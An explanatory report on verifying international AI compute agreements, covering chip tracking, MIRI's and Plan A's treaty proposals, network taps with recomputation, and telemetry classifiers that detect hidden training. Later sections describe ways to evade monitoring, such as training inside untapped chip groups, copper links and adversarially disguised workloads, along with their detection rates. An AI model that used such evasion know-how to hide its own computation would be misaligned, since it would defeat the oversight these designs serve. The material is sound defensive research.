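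Authority over a chip's rules could be shared. Under the flexHEG plan, the power to change them could belong to the chip's owner, one government or a group of states that must agree. Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules, which would presumably protect some uses from later restrictions. But Ansari found no detailed design for sharing control among governments, and he rates remote shutdown as politically speculative even if engineers can build it.

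Another answer is to separate reporting from control. A chip can prove roughly where it is without containing an off-switch, and the Chip Security Act would give the government no power to disable chips, according to Infobae. This separation makes location checks much easier to defend, though foreign buyers may doubt that it will last. Foster has said that next year he will introduce a bill requiring each advanced processor to verify that it has a licence before going online.

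### Lost sales and chips already sold

The chip industry fears that customers will turn to foreign suppliers if American chips come with tracking. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology and would profit from the law, disagreed in a letter to congressional leaders. They said that better verification would speed up export approvals, open new markets and lead to larger contracts, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report.

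O'Gara and colleagues make a more disinterested case for reliable location checks. If the United States worries about smuggling through a third country, it may restrict all sales there, but the checks could let sales continue. They add that governments would need very high confidence before relaxing existing controls. Neither side has given figures for how many customers would leave or how many new export licences would follow.

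These measures are harder to apply to chips already in use. A software update could add location checks to chips that have a protected key, but it could not add a guarantee processor or a new off-switch circuit. Whoever holds a smuggled chip also has no reason to install the update. Under the committee's wording, the Chip Security Act appears to cover a chip that is already abroad only if someone re-exports or transfers it.

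Newer chips will gradually make the old ones less important. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year, today's chips would make up about 6% of it after four years. That makes a rule about the largest models easier to enforce, because they will need the newest hardware. But the old chips could still carry out a training run of 10^25 FLOP as well as they can now.

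## Proposed agreements between states and their inspection methods

Unlike a law on chip exports, which can exempt most chips already abroad, an agreement between rival states must cover existing chips, because each side will suspect the other of keeping some back for a secret project. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of such an agreement can depend on whether states can tell if the others are complying. Two groups have written detailed plans for an agreement led by the United States and China, and the RAND paper by Baker and colleagues describes tools that could help verify compliance with either one.

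### MIRI's ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI staff members (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a halt to work on AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until such systems can be developed safely, potentially for decades. People could keep using today's models.

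The rule on training has three tiers:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP**, nobody may train a model.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP**, developers need approval, and the coalition monitors the run.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP**, developers need no permission.

The upper threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's. The agreement would ban training above it, whereas the EU and California laws only add duties above theirs. The ban would have covered two openly published models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

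Another rule would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 24 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and more than six and a half years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. Even at constant peak speed, they would take two years to reach the upper threshold. A single unmonitored group of chips could therefore reach the middle tier within a month, but could hardly complete a prohibited run alone.

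To build a register of chips, the coalition would first have to find the existing ones. Governments would use supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, power-consumption monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects another. They would then track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant features on the chips made some visits unnecessary.

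A related draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives more detail on what happens on site. Its Article VII lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms, operators' declarations, and re-running declared work at the treaty agency's own facility. It also lists measurements of power, heat and network traffic, which are forms of operational telemetry. A technical secretariat would choose among these methods and update them.

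The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it. They therefore want to stop research that leads to more capable general-purpose models, while exempting narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. Governments would monitor compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

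If a state broke the rules openly, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions. Its members could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project.

### Plan A's rising ceiling

The AI Futures Project, best known for its earlier forecast *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a scenario about what governments should do. In it, the American and Chinese governments adopt "Plan A" and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a co-author, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* and defends its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

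Under Plan A, companies continue to train new models, but only in monitored data centres and below a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when systems are about as capable as the most gifted humans, and use those systems to work on making more powerful ones safe.

Under MIRI's rule, inspectors have to establish how much computing went into a model. A capability ceiling would also require them to test what the model can do, and to know that they were testing the right model and that the tests were good enough. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using secure features on AI chips to show that the tested model is the one in use, but they warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

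Chip factories, their customers and data centres would all have to register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, an earlier post on the project's blog, lists an international chip registry as one mechanism that Plan A might need. Data centres that train models would enter the size of their runs in a public database, and it would have to be possible to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China halt their work at any time.

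The two governments would trace existing chips through the records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, and move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side could send auditors. Alexander reports the project's estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of the chips. He says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. He has recommended grants to organisations working on it, so he is not a neutral judge of its prospects.

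The two plans differ most on research. MIRI's plan would restrict the spread of better training methods, while Plan A would require companies to publish theirs so that others with the same amount of compute could build comparable models.

### Why both plans go after old chips

Scher and colleagues would not simply wait for new chips to outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's supply. They also reject voluntary registration, since each government would assume the other was hiding some of its chips.

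MIRI's plan still lets the registered chips run. This keeps existing AI services available, but it shortens what arms-control experts call breakout time, the time a state needs to build what an agreement prohibits after abandoning it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the coalition dismantled both the chips and the factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They hope good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules will make dismantling them unnecessary.

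### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rule to the states. They conclude that governments could eventually oversee AI work on thousands of high-end chips, without exposing each other's secrets, by using six largely independent layers of verification. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people.

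| Layer | Whom the verifier has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Commercial versions exist, but protection against a state with physical access needs more research |
| Network taps, which record traffic between servers | Whoever built the recorder and checked that all traffic passes through it | In development |
| External sensors, for example on power cables | Whoever built and installed the sensor, and the researchers who linked its readings to types of work | Early research |
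| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who know about a violation and dare to report it | Governments could start soon, with legal protection |
| Interviews with staff | Employees who may fear their own government | Possible soon, if the host state allows access |
| Intelligence gathering | The verifier's own agencies | States already do it |

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that engineers could fit quickly to existing data centres, without the long wait for new chips.

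Additional layers of verification help only if they fail for different reasons. If each of the six layers has an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, a violation escapes them all one time in 64. If fear of punishment silences both whistleblowers and interviewees, those two layers count as one, and the chance of escape rises to one in 32. A state that refused entry to inspectors could disable several layers at once, although the refusal would itself be a warning.

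### Two ways to rule out a large run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to show that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart describe two main ways to do this.

In compute accounting, the verifier classifies enough of the declared chip-hours to rule out a violation, perhaps by re-running some of the work or comparing the declarations with measurements of the chips.

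How much chip time can go unexplained depends heavily on the threshold. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s provide 216 million chip-hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least 28 million of them, even at peak speed, so the verifier can rule it out after accounting for a little over 87% of the time. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, the verifier must account for about 99.87%. MIRI's low threshold therefore requires far more accurate records than one set at the level of American state law.

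Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying workloads from power and other high-level measurements would be difficult against a well-resourced state. Temporary access to the operator's code could make it feasible, because the verifier could then record correctly labelled examples on the same machines. Re-running work would require a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

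The second way is to limit the links between small groups of chips, which makes it hard to use many groups on one model. The proposal's example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. Mostly text has to pass through the slow link when a model answers questions, but groups that train a model together also have to exchange gradients.

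If the external link carries 10 megabytes per second, it can send roughly 2.5 million tokens of text every second, at four bytes each. The gradients for a model with a trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, so sending them once would take almost 28 hours. Sending them at each of 100,000 training steps would take more than 300 years.

Scher and Thiergart consider this approach especially promising. Inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring, but no access to the operator's code. They think it would require only minor changes to existing technology, unlike the limits built into new chips that Ansari rated as speculative.

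Training methods keep needing less communication, which weakens the limit. If developers learned to train a model of this size with ten thousand times less traffic, the 300 years would shrink to about 12 days. Each group can also still train a model by itself. At 30% of peak speed, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten months, so the groups would have to be smaller to enforce MIRI's threshold. They would be small enough for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which one group would need more than 80 years to reach. A slow link would also hamper legitimate services that send out a lot of data, such as video generation.

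A state could try to spread a forbidden training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, and they prefer tracking chips to searching for suspicious buildings. Most of the mechanisms they examined need years of further research. In the meantime, they argue, physical inspections can often make up for the missing technology, if governments allow them.

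### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear arms control is the usual model for these agreements. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), each country agrees the details of its inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would similarly put most details in annexes, and it describes its numerical thresholds as guesses. An AI agreement would need this flexibility even more than the NPT, because its thresholds would go out of date as training methods improved.

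Scher and colleagues propose building up AI agreements in stages, as states did with arms control, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The engineering firm Amodo Design, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, credits verification technology with making nuclear cooperation possible. Amodo tests AI verification tools, so it has an interest in the comparison, but Scher and Thiergart also say that effective verification has helped bring about agreements.

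Inspecting AI chips differs from inspecting nuclear material in what inspectors would have to look for. Fuel for ordinary nuclear power stations is not enriched enough for a bomb, and an inspector can measure the difference. The same H100 chip can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model, so an AI inspector has to find out what the chip is doing. The computation needed to train a model of a given capability also falls threefold every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. Anyone who obtained a trained model could make any number of copies, unlike a state that removed a warhead from a site.

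Arms control is also a poor guide to how long an AI agreement might last. Alexander notes that START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine led to the suspension of New START in 2023, and it expired in 2026. He says the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. MIRI's halt might have to last for decades. Plan A treats collapse as the greatest risk of moving too slowly, and aims to finish the work within a decade or two.

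### From the July letter to the US-China dialogue

Scher and colleagues said in November 2025 that there was no political will for their agreement. Interest in slower development has grown since then. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The think tank IFP counts more than 1,300 signatories and says they asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research (AI systems developing better AI) through international coordination.

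The letter asks for the means to slow down, including better verification tools. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures.

The United States and China announced their current AI dialogue after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Officials can use the dialogue to discuss verification, but MIRI's agreement and Plan A would both require the two countries to open their data centres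 to each other's inspectors.

### Secret facilities

A government could sign an agreement and still keep a hidden data centre. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but they expect the risk to grow as governments come to see the military value of AI. This is one reason they argue for acting early.

Plan A accepts that some chips will stay hidden. If a country owned the equivalent of a million H100s and concealed 1.5% of them, 15,000 chips would be outside the scheme. At 30% of peak speed, these could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in under three days and a 10^25 FLOP run in less than four weeks. That would be a serious breach of MIRI's rules.

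The AI Futures Project replies that a hidden project of this relative size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. This claim depends on the speed of AI progress, which inspectors cannot check in advance. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty". The time needed also depends on how quickly training methods improve, because better methods make the same hidden chips more useful.

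### Surveillance

Several critics of Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander compares the rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections. He expects the chip industry to go from average regulation to being one of the most heavily regulated industries in America, while ordinary people would hardly notice. He also says the Trump administration had already, in January 2026, imposed customer checks and physical-security requirements on certain chip sales to China.

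In his main text, Alexander puts the chip industry at about the 95th percentile for regulatory burden under Plan A. In a footnote, he attributes that guess to a chip expert and says his own was the 75th.

His comparison works well for factories and data centres but is harder to apply to consumer devices. The project estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and Alexander thinks no government could do this secretly. But if production of these devices were on course to roughly double, Plan A might include taxing them or requiring designs that cannot train AI.

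The objection is stronger against MIRI's agreement, because governments would monitor researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, and suggest multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Readers will find that argument persuasive only if they already expect superintelligence fairly soon.

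### Freezing progress

MIRI's agreement would mean giving up the benefits of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that loss because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving safety problems and broadly agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. But a temporary halt could become permanent if the parties cannot agree that these conditions have been met. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it is unclear what should determine when limits are relaxed, and proposes criteria for choosing the conditions.

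Plan A answers the objection by letting the ceiling rise, which exposes it to the opposite criticism. One commenter on the project's announcement argued that researchers might still discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, replied that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter limits if there was political support. Another commenter doubted that secrecy would help, because if the American and Chinese governments both knew of such a method, each could use it without the other finding out.

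### Unequal burdens

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement. Alexander reports that Plan A's designers think China would accept a deal partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

Other countries would have much less say. In MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, which could admit other powerful states later. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that it can change the rules quickly. Countries that joined the agreement could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, while those that refused could face sanctions. Under Plan A, only the United States and China could halt the chips. Other countries would be observers with little or no vote, and would receive data centres, access to the models and a share of the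 wealth that AI produces.

The AI Futures Project expects its publication rule to spread that power. It predicts that by 2035, under Plan A, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Alexander is less confident. He worries that a government might adopt Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but drop its duty to publish training methods.

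## Network taps and recomputation in a data centre

MIRI's agreement and Plan A would both have inspectors check what AI chips are doing inside a rival state's data centres, many of which already exist. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, describes a system that engineers could add to these data centres. The system would record the traffic in and out of the AI servers, then rerun a sample of their work on chips that both sides supply.

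Cankaya plans for a worst case in which the operator is a government secretly working with all its companies to break the agreement, and the verifier is another government that would like to steal the operator's model weights and data. He assumes that the operator will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden, so the system has to make getting caught likely enough to outweigh the gain, but doesn't have to stop every violation. He wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy.

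### Totals or every workload

A verifier could try to establish only totals, such as the FLOP that went into a model or the share of chip time spent on training. Cankaya expects this would not be enough for an agreement between rivals, because many of the rules they might want are not about amounts. His examples include a list of approved models, which would cover use inside a company as well as public release, and a list of banned uses, such as fraud or help with biological weapons. Totals might not reveal a banned use of an approved model, because it can take much the same amount of computing as a permitted use.

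He therefore wants evidence that identifies every workload, down to individual forward passes. He thinks the hardest violation to catch is using an approved model for a banned purpose. A system that could catch this by recomputing the work could also catch an unapproved model or a hidden training run.

The main argument for coarser measurements is that they could be ready sooner. A commenter on Cankaya's draft, influenced by Seferis and Fist, suggested using data that cloud companies already collect to flag workloads that might be training. A flag would be enough to send an inspector, though it wouldn't prove that training had taken place. If developers are racing now, a rough warning system this year may be more useful than a precise one several years later.

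Whether coarse measurements are enough depends on the rule. They suit a limit on large training runs, which restricts the amount of computing, but they cannot show which model answered a question or what the question was. Governments could start with coarse measurements and add detailed records later.

### One request through the system

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot that runs in a monitored data centre.

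1. **The operator declares the work.** It keeps a log, called a manifest, that labels the recorded traffic. An entry might state that one stretch of traffic was the reply to a particular request.
2. **A tap records the traffic.** The question and the reply cross a monitored link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The tap captures them along with everything else on the link, including file transfers and maintenance commands.
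3. **The tap commits to the record.** It computes a hash of each bundle of traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it exactly. If the operator later changed a single character, the hash would no longer match.
4. **The verifier picks a sample.** It names some of the hashes. The operator must then deliver the matching traffic, manifest entries and technical settings to an auditing environment, a small group of computers inside its own data centre with no open connection to the outside.
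5. **Several parties recompute the work.** The auditing environment holds at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each checks the traffic against the hashes and runs the declared model on the recorded question to see whether it produces the recorded reply. Screening software then checks whether the model and the use are permitted.
6. **The clusters compare verdicts.** A result leaves only if they agree, and both sides receive the same copy. If all is well, it might contain nothing but the hashes that the verifier asked about.

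If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. A recomputed reply that differs from the recorded one is harder to interpret, since the cause could be a false declaration, a wrong setting or a technical fault. If the clusters produce different results, no data leaves and the two sides investigate.

The sampling follows the same formula as Shavit's chip inspections. Cankaya and colleagues would need 3,200 random checks to detect a false share of 0.1% with 96% confidence. In their example of 200,000 GPUs handling about 17 billion requests a day, even 0.1% would be 17 million requests.

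### Why each side brings its own chips

The duplication is there because nobody knows how to prove that a complicated chip is free of hidden changes. Researchers have altered chips during manufacture in ways that are very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and, according to Cankaya, succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

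In his design, the parts that both sides have to trust are simple optical ones. The main example is a splitter, made of two glass fibres fused so that the same light reaches two receivers. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope. The operator uses a splitter to see every hash that the verifier's tap sends out. The operator then recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.

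Fast AI chips are too complicated for either side to secure fully, so each side would pair them with a much simpler device of its own. This device would give the fast chip the recorded input and compare the chip's output with the output the operator claimed. It would withhold the claimed output from the chip so that a compromised chip could not copy it.

Under these arrangements, weights and customer data stay in the operator's building. But the verifier's computers there handle them in readable form, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. Deliberate faults could also reveal a little information, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate. He leaves open whether every data centre should have its own auditing environment. Fewer environments would be easier to guard, but the operator would have to send its secrets between sites.

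### Getting the same answer twice

The check works best if an honest recomputation reproduces the recorded output exactly. Rounding can make two runs of the same computation differ, which also makes training transcripts hard to check. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested how serious this problem is for inference.

He ran language models repeatedly on rented NVIDIA chips with two common, unmodified software packages. The results matched to the last bit when he kept the chip type, software versions, weights, number format, division of work among chips and batch size (the number of requests the chips process together) the same. Separate cards of the same type also gave identical results. Only the batch size changes during normal service, so the operator would have to log one extra whole number for each forward pass.

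A few compressed models were the exception. Their software added numbers in an unpredictable order, so repeated runs gave different results. The same model became repeatable with a different routine. An operator would have to avoid software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

Cankaya also showed that the verifier doesn't need the operator's type of chip. He wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the arithmetic of four NVIDIA chip types, including the A100 and H100, bit for bit. Most of the tests covered individual parts of Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, though he also checked one full forward pass. The program is a proof of concept, and he hasn't optimised it for speed.

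Training is harder to repeat than inference, because each step depends on the one before and involves more software. A commenter on the working paper argued that keeping every component repeatable across a whole fleet would slow honest work and push it onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already normal for inference. The commenter accepted this, but they still disagreed about training. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

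That order is still of some use for a treaty that limits training. If an operator declares a cluster to be for inference only, the verifier can test whether the outgoing traffic consists of replies from approved models. It would be less useful for clusters that are allowed to train.

### Traffic, storage and cost

The volume of traffic depends on where the taps go. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, estimates it for a unit of 256 NVIDIA GPUs that serves a chatbot. Using throughput figures published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, he calculates that the unit produces about 385,000 tokens per second. Each token travels in its own small data package of about 250 bytes, so:

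385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second, or 0.77 gigabits per second

An ordinary network card can handle more than ten times that. For 200,000 GPUs, the total is about 600 gigabits per second.

Storage is more demanding. At that rate the operator would have to keep about 8 terabytes a day for each unit and 6,500 terabytes a day for the whole data centre. Nearly all of this is packaging. In Cankaya's example, sending the word "Hello" takes 228 characters. The operator could store much less if it could regenerate the packages exactly, but this needs special networking software. Cankaya considers it feasible to store all the outside traffic indefinitely.

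Traffic between the chips inside a data centre is far heavier, and storing all of it is infeasible. Cankaya proposes recording only random samples of it, though it might be possible to hash all traffic between the chips and the storage systems.

| Where the taps go | What they capture | Estimated upfront cost, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Requests, replies, commands | Under 0.01% |
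| Links to storage | Training data, saved models | About 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Optical links between chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | About 0.2% to 1.5% |

To test the lowest figure, Cankaya allowed for a hundred times the expected outside traffic. The hardware then came to $885,000, compared with an estimated $9.3 billion for Colossus 1, a data centre of the AI company xAI. But the hardware estimates cover only the taps. The auditing environment, guards and regular inspections could easily cost more.

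### What exists so far

Most of the system has been designed but not built. Stock exchanges already use fast taps to keep records for regulators, but those taps serve a single authority that everyone accepts. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a tap for two parties that distrust each other, and they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Amodo Design has the nearest thing to a working prototype. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot, still being built, that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The pilot compares the original and recomputed outputs using DiFR, a statistical method that doesn't require an exact match. Cankaya describes DiFR as an efficient way to detect whether an operator has replaced the declared model with, for example, a more compressed version. He also points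 to a note Amodo published in June 2026 on verification algorithms for both inference and training. Amodo's overview of the pilot gives no error rates or costs. The firm has separate projects on hashing traffic, analysing power use and wiping memory.

The same overview describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the verification methods there, and publishes the failures as well as the successes. It is good that this team controls the testing and reporting, since the companies that build these tools would profit from their adoption.

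*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes three measures, and its author would be confident that checks on inference would substantially slow hidden training only if at least one of them worked. Proofs of computing or memory use could account for more than 95% of the computation, operators could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recomputation could cut the capacity for unrecorded communication to below 0.01%. The author knew of no prototype that had achieved any of these.

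Cankaya has changed his view since June. In a later note on the draft, he calls version 0.2 "already outdated" because he had underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs could be useful. They could replace the auditing environment, which he finds cumbersome. Each proof takes a lot of computation, but this matters less when the operator has to prove only a sample of requests. One 2024 system takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya calculates that at this speed, 100 of the 200,000 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all of these passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of all requests broke the rules. He also now sees promise in ways of collecting evidence that are less invasive than taps, though they still need work.

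### False alarms

Recomputation can give a clear pass or fail, but screening for permitted uses cannot. Cankaya suggests that AI systems could read the sampled work and judge whether it is permitted. If such a system wrongly flagged 1% of lawful requests, 3,200 checks a day would produce about 32 false alarms. Commenters on the draft pointed out that a verifier who receives many false alarms may learn to dismiss real ones, which would weaken the deterrent the design depends on.

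Cankaya acknowledges the problem and wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors and agree on a procedure for deciding whether each alarm came from a fault or from cheating, but he doesn't say what that procedure would be. Until someone works it out, the design is better suited to rules that can be checked with a definite answer, such as a requirement that a model be on an approved list.

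### What taps and declarations miss

The system covers only data centres the verifier knows about. When a commenter raised this limitation, Cankaya agreed that tracking chips is very important but treated it as a separate, mostly political problem.

Cankaya and colleagues aim to use taps on the outside links to stop an operator from getting the results of undeclared work out unnoticed. Even at a known site, these taps do not directly prevent the work. Taps on the internal links would monitor the work more closely, but they miss any traffic that stays below the network level where they are installed. Some of Google's groups of AI chips contain more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya notes that a whole frontier training run could take place within one group without crossing a tap between groups. Many newer NVIDIA racks connect their chips with copper cables, which optical splitters cannot tap. Cankaya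 expects that monitoring these cables would require help from the manufacturers and at least a year of preparation.

Training runs spread over several data centres are also harder to verify, because the links between sites carry huge amounts of data and are hard to guard. Cankaya doesn't consider this an immediate obstacle, since he expects future clusters to be large enough for pre-training at one site. Kryś and colleagues found that several AI labs were already using more than one site.

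A power meter could help detect undeclared work at known sites, because chips need electricity whether or not their traffic crosses a tap. The physical sensors in Cankaya's design detect radio or sound signals that might carry information out of the building, and do not measure computing.

His design includes resource accounting, in which the verifier uses the recomputed sample to work out how busy the chips should have been. Suppose the records for a 256-GPU unit show only a tenth of the replies it could have produced overnight. The other nine-tenths of its capacity may have been idle or used for something undeclared. At the rate in Sastry and colleagues' example, 256 H100s in heavy use draw about 320 kilowatts. If a meter showed close to that all night, the verifier would have a reason to ask what the chips were doing. The explanation could be innocent, such as inefficient software or unusually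 long requests, and the meter reading alone would not identify the work.

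## Classifying work from GPU telemetry

Second-by-second changes in a chip's readings are better evidence of what it is doing than its total power use over a night. NVIDIA's chips report their power draw, temperature, memory use and similar measurements through a software interface called the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). Collecting these readings barely slows the chip's other work and gives no access to code, data or weights.

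*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which MIRI published in June 2026, tests whether these readings are enough to recognise training. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari read nine NVML counters about once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and graphics rendering. The researchers disguised the training in many of them. MIRI campaigns for a treaty that would need tools like this, so it has an interest in the result, but the paper reports the classifier's failures in detail.

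### How training looks different

Training includes a backward pass and inference does not, so training takes about three times as much computation per token and, according to Rahman and Tajdari, about three times as much energy. They consider this the hardest difference to remove. But NVML does not count tokens, so a verifier who sees high energy use cannot tell from that alone whether a chip is training or serving many customers.

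The cycle of a training step is easier to use. The chip does a lot of arithmetic during the forward and backward passes, then mostly moves numbers in and out of memory during the parameter update, when its power draw briefly drops. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured a chip's current with an external probe and found this drop to be the most recognisable part of training.

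Memory use also differs, because a training job must store gradients and intermediate results as well as the weights. The classifier therefore measures how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds and how long it takes to level off. If a training job runs on several chips, the exchange of gradients between them adds a regular pattern of traffic.

A single snapshot of a workload cannot reliably show whether it is training. One common measure is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a computation performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 and found that 101 of them (35%) had an arithmetic intensity within the range for training. Processing a long prompt, for instance, can have almost the same arithmetic intensity as training. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a classifier has to look at patterns over time.

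Telemetry sampled once a second cannot properly capture a cycle shorter than two seconds, and training steps on small models can be much shorter than that.

### A forest of decision trees

The software first cuts each recording into 30-second windows, starting a new one every 15 seconds. It describes each window with 166 numbers, called features. Most are simple statistics, such as the average, the spread and the highest value of each counter. Others measure how closely a reading resembles the one a few seconds earlier, or how strongly the power draw repeats in a regular cycle.

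A **decision tree** classifies windows through a series of yes-or-no tests on these features. The first test might be whether the power draw varies by more than a certain amount, and the next whether the variation repeats every few seconds, continuing until the tree reaches a label. The software builds the tree from labeled examples, choosing at each point the test that best separates them.

A single tree tends to learn patterns that appear in its examples only by chance. A **random forest** reduces this problem by combining the answers of many trees, 400 in this case. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the examples and can choose from only a few randomly selected features at each question.

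Rahman and Tajdari use two forests in turn. The first classifies a job as AI or non-AI, relying heavily on how much memory and power it uses. If the job is AI, the second classifies it as training or inference. The second forest uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings, not their absolute levels, so it can't learn, for example, that a particular chip drew 400 watts in the training examples.

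Accuracy depends on how the method combines the features. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a fixed weight and adds them up, was right 89.8% of the time, against 98.2% for the random forest. The length of the window matters much less, as cutting it to five seconds lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Familiar and unfamiliar work

Across the whole collection, the classifier caught 98.9% of training (its detection rate, or recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

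These figures describe kinds of work that were included in the classifier's training data. The researchers divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. All windows from one run stayed in the same group, but the classifier could still learn from other runs of the same kind, including runs with the same disguise.

The harder tests each left out one whole kind of work. The disguises came from five rounds in which the researchers first played the operator and tried to defeat the classifier, then played the verifier and retrained it. In the last round, the operator could study the classifier's inner workings.

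| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Undisguised work of a kind left out of the training examples | 97.6% classified correctly on average |
| Disguises with examples in the training data | 100% detected |
| 18 kinds of disguise from the first four rounds, each left out in turn | 95.2% detected on average, 59% for the worst |
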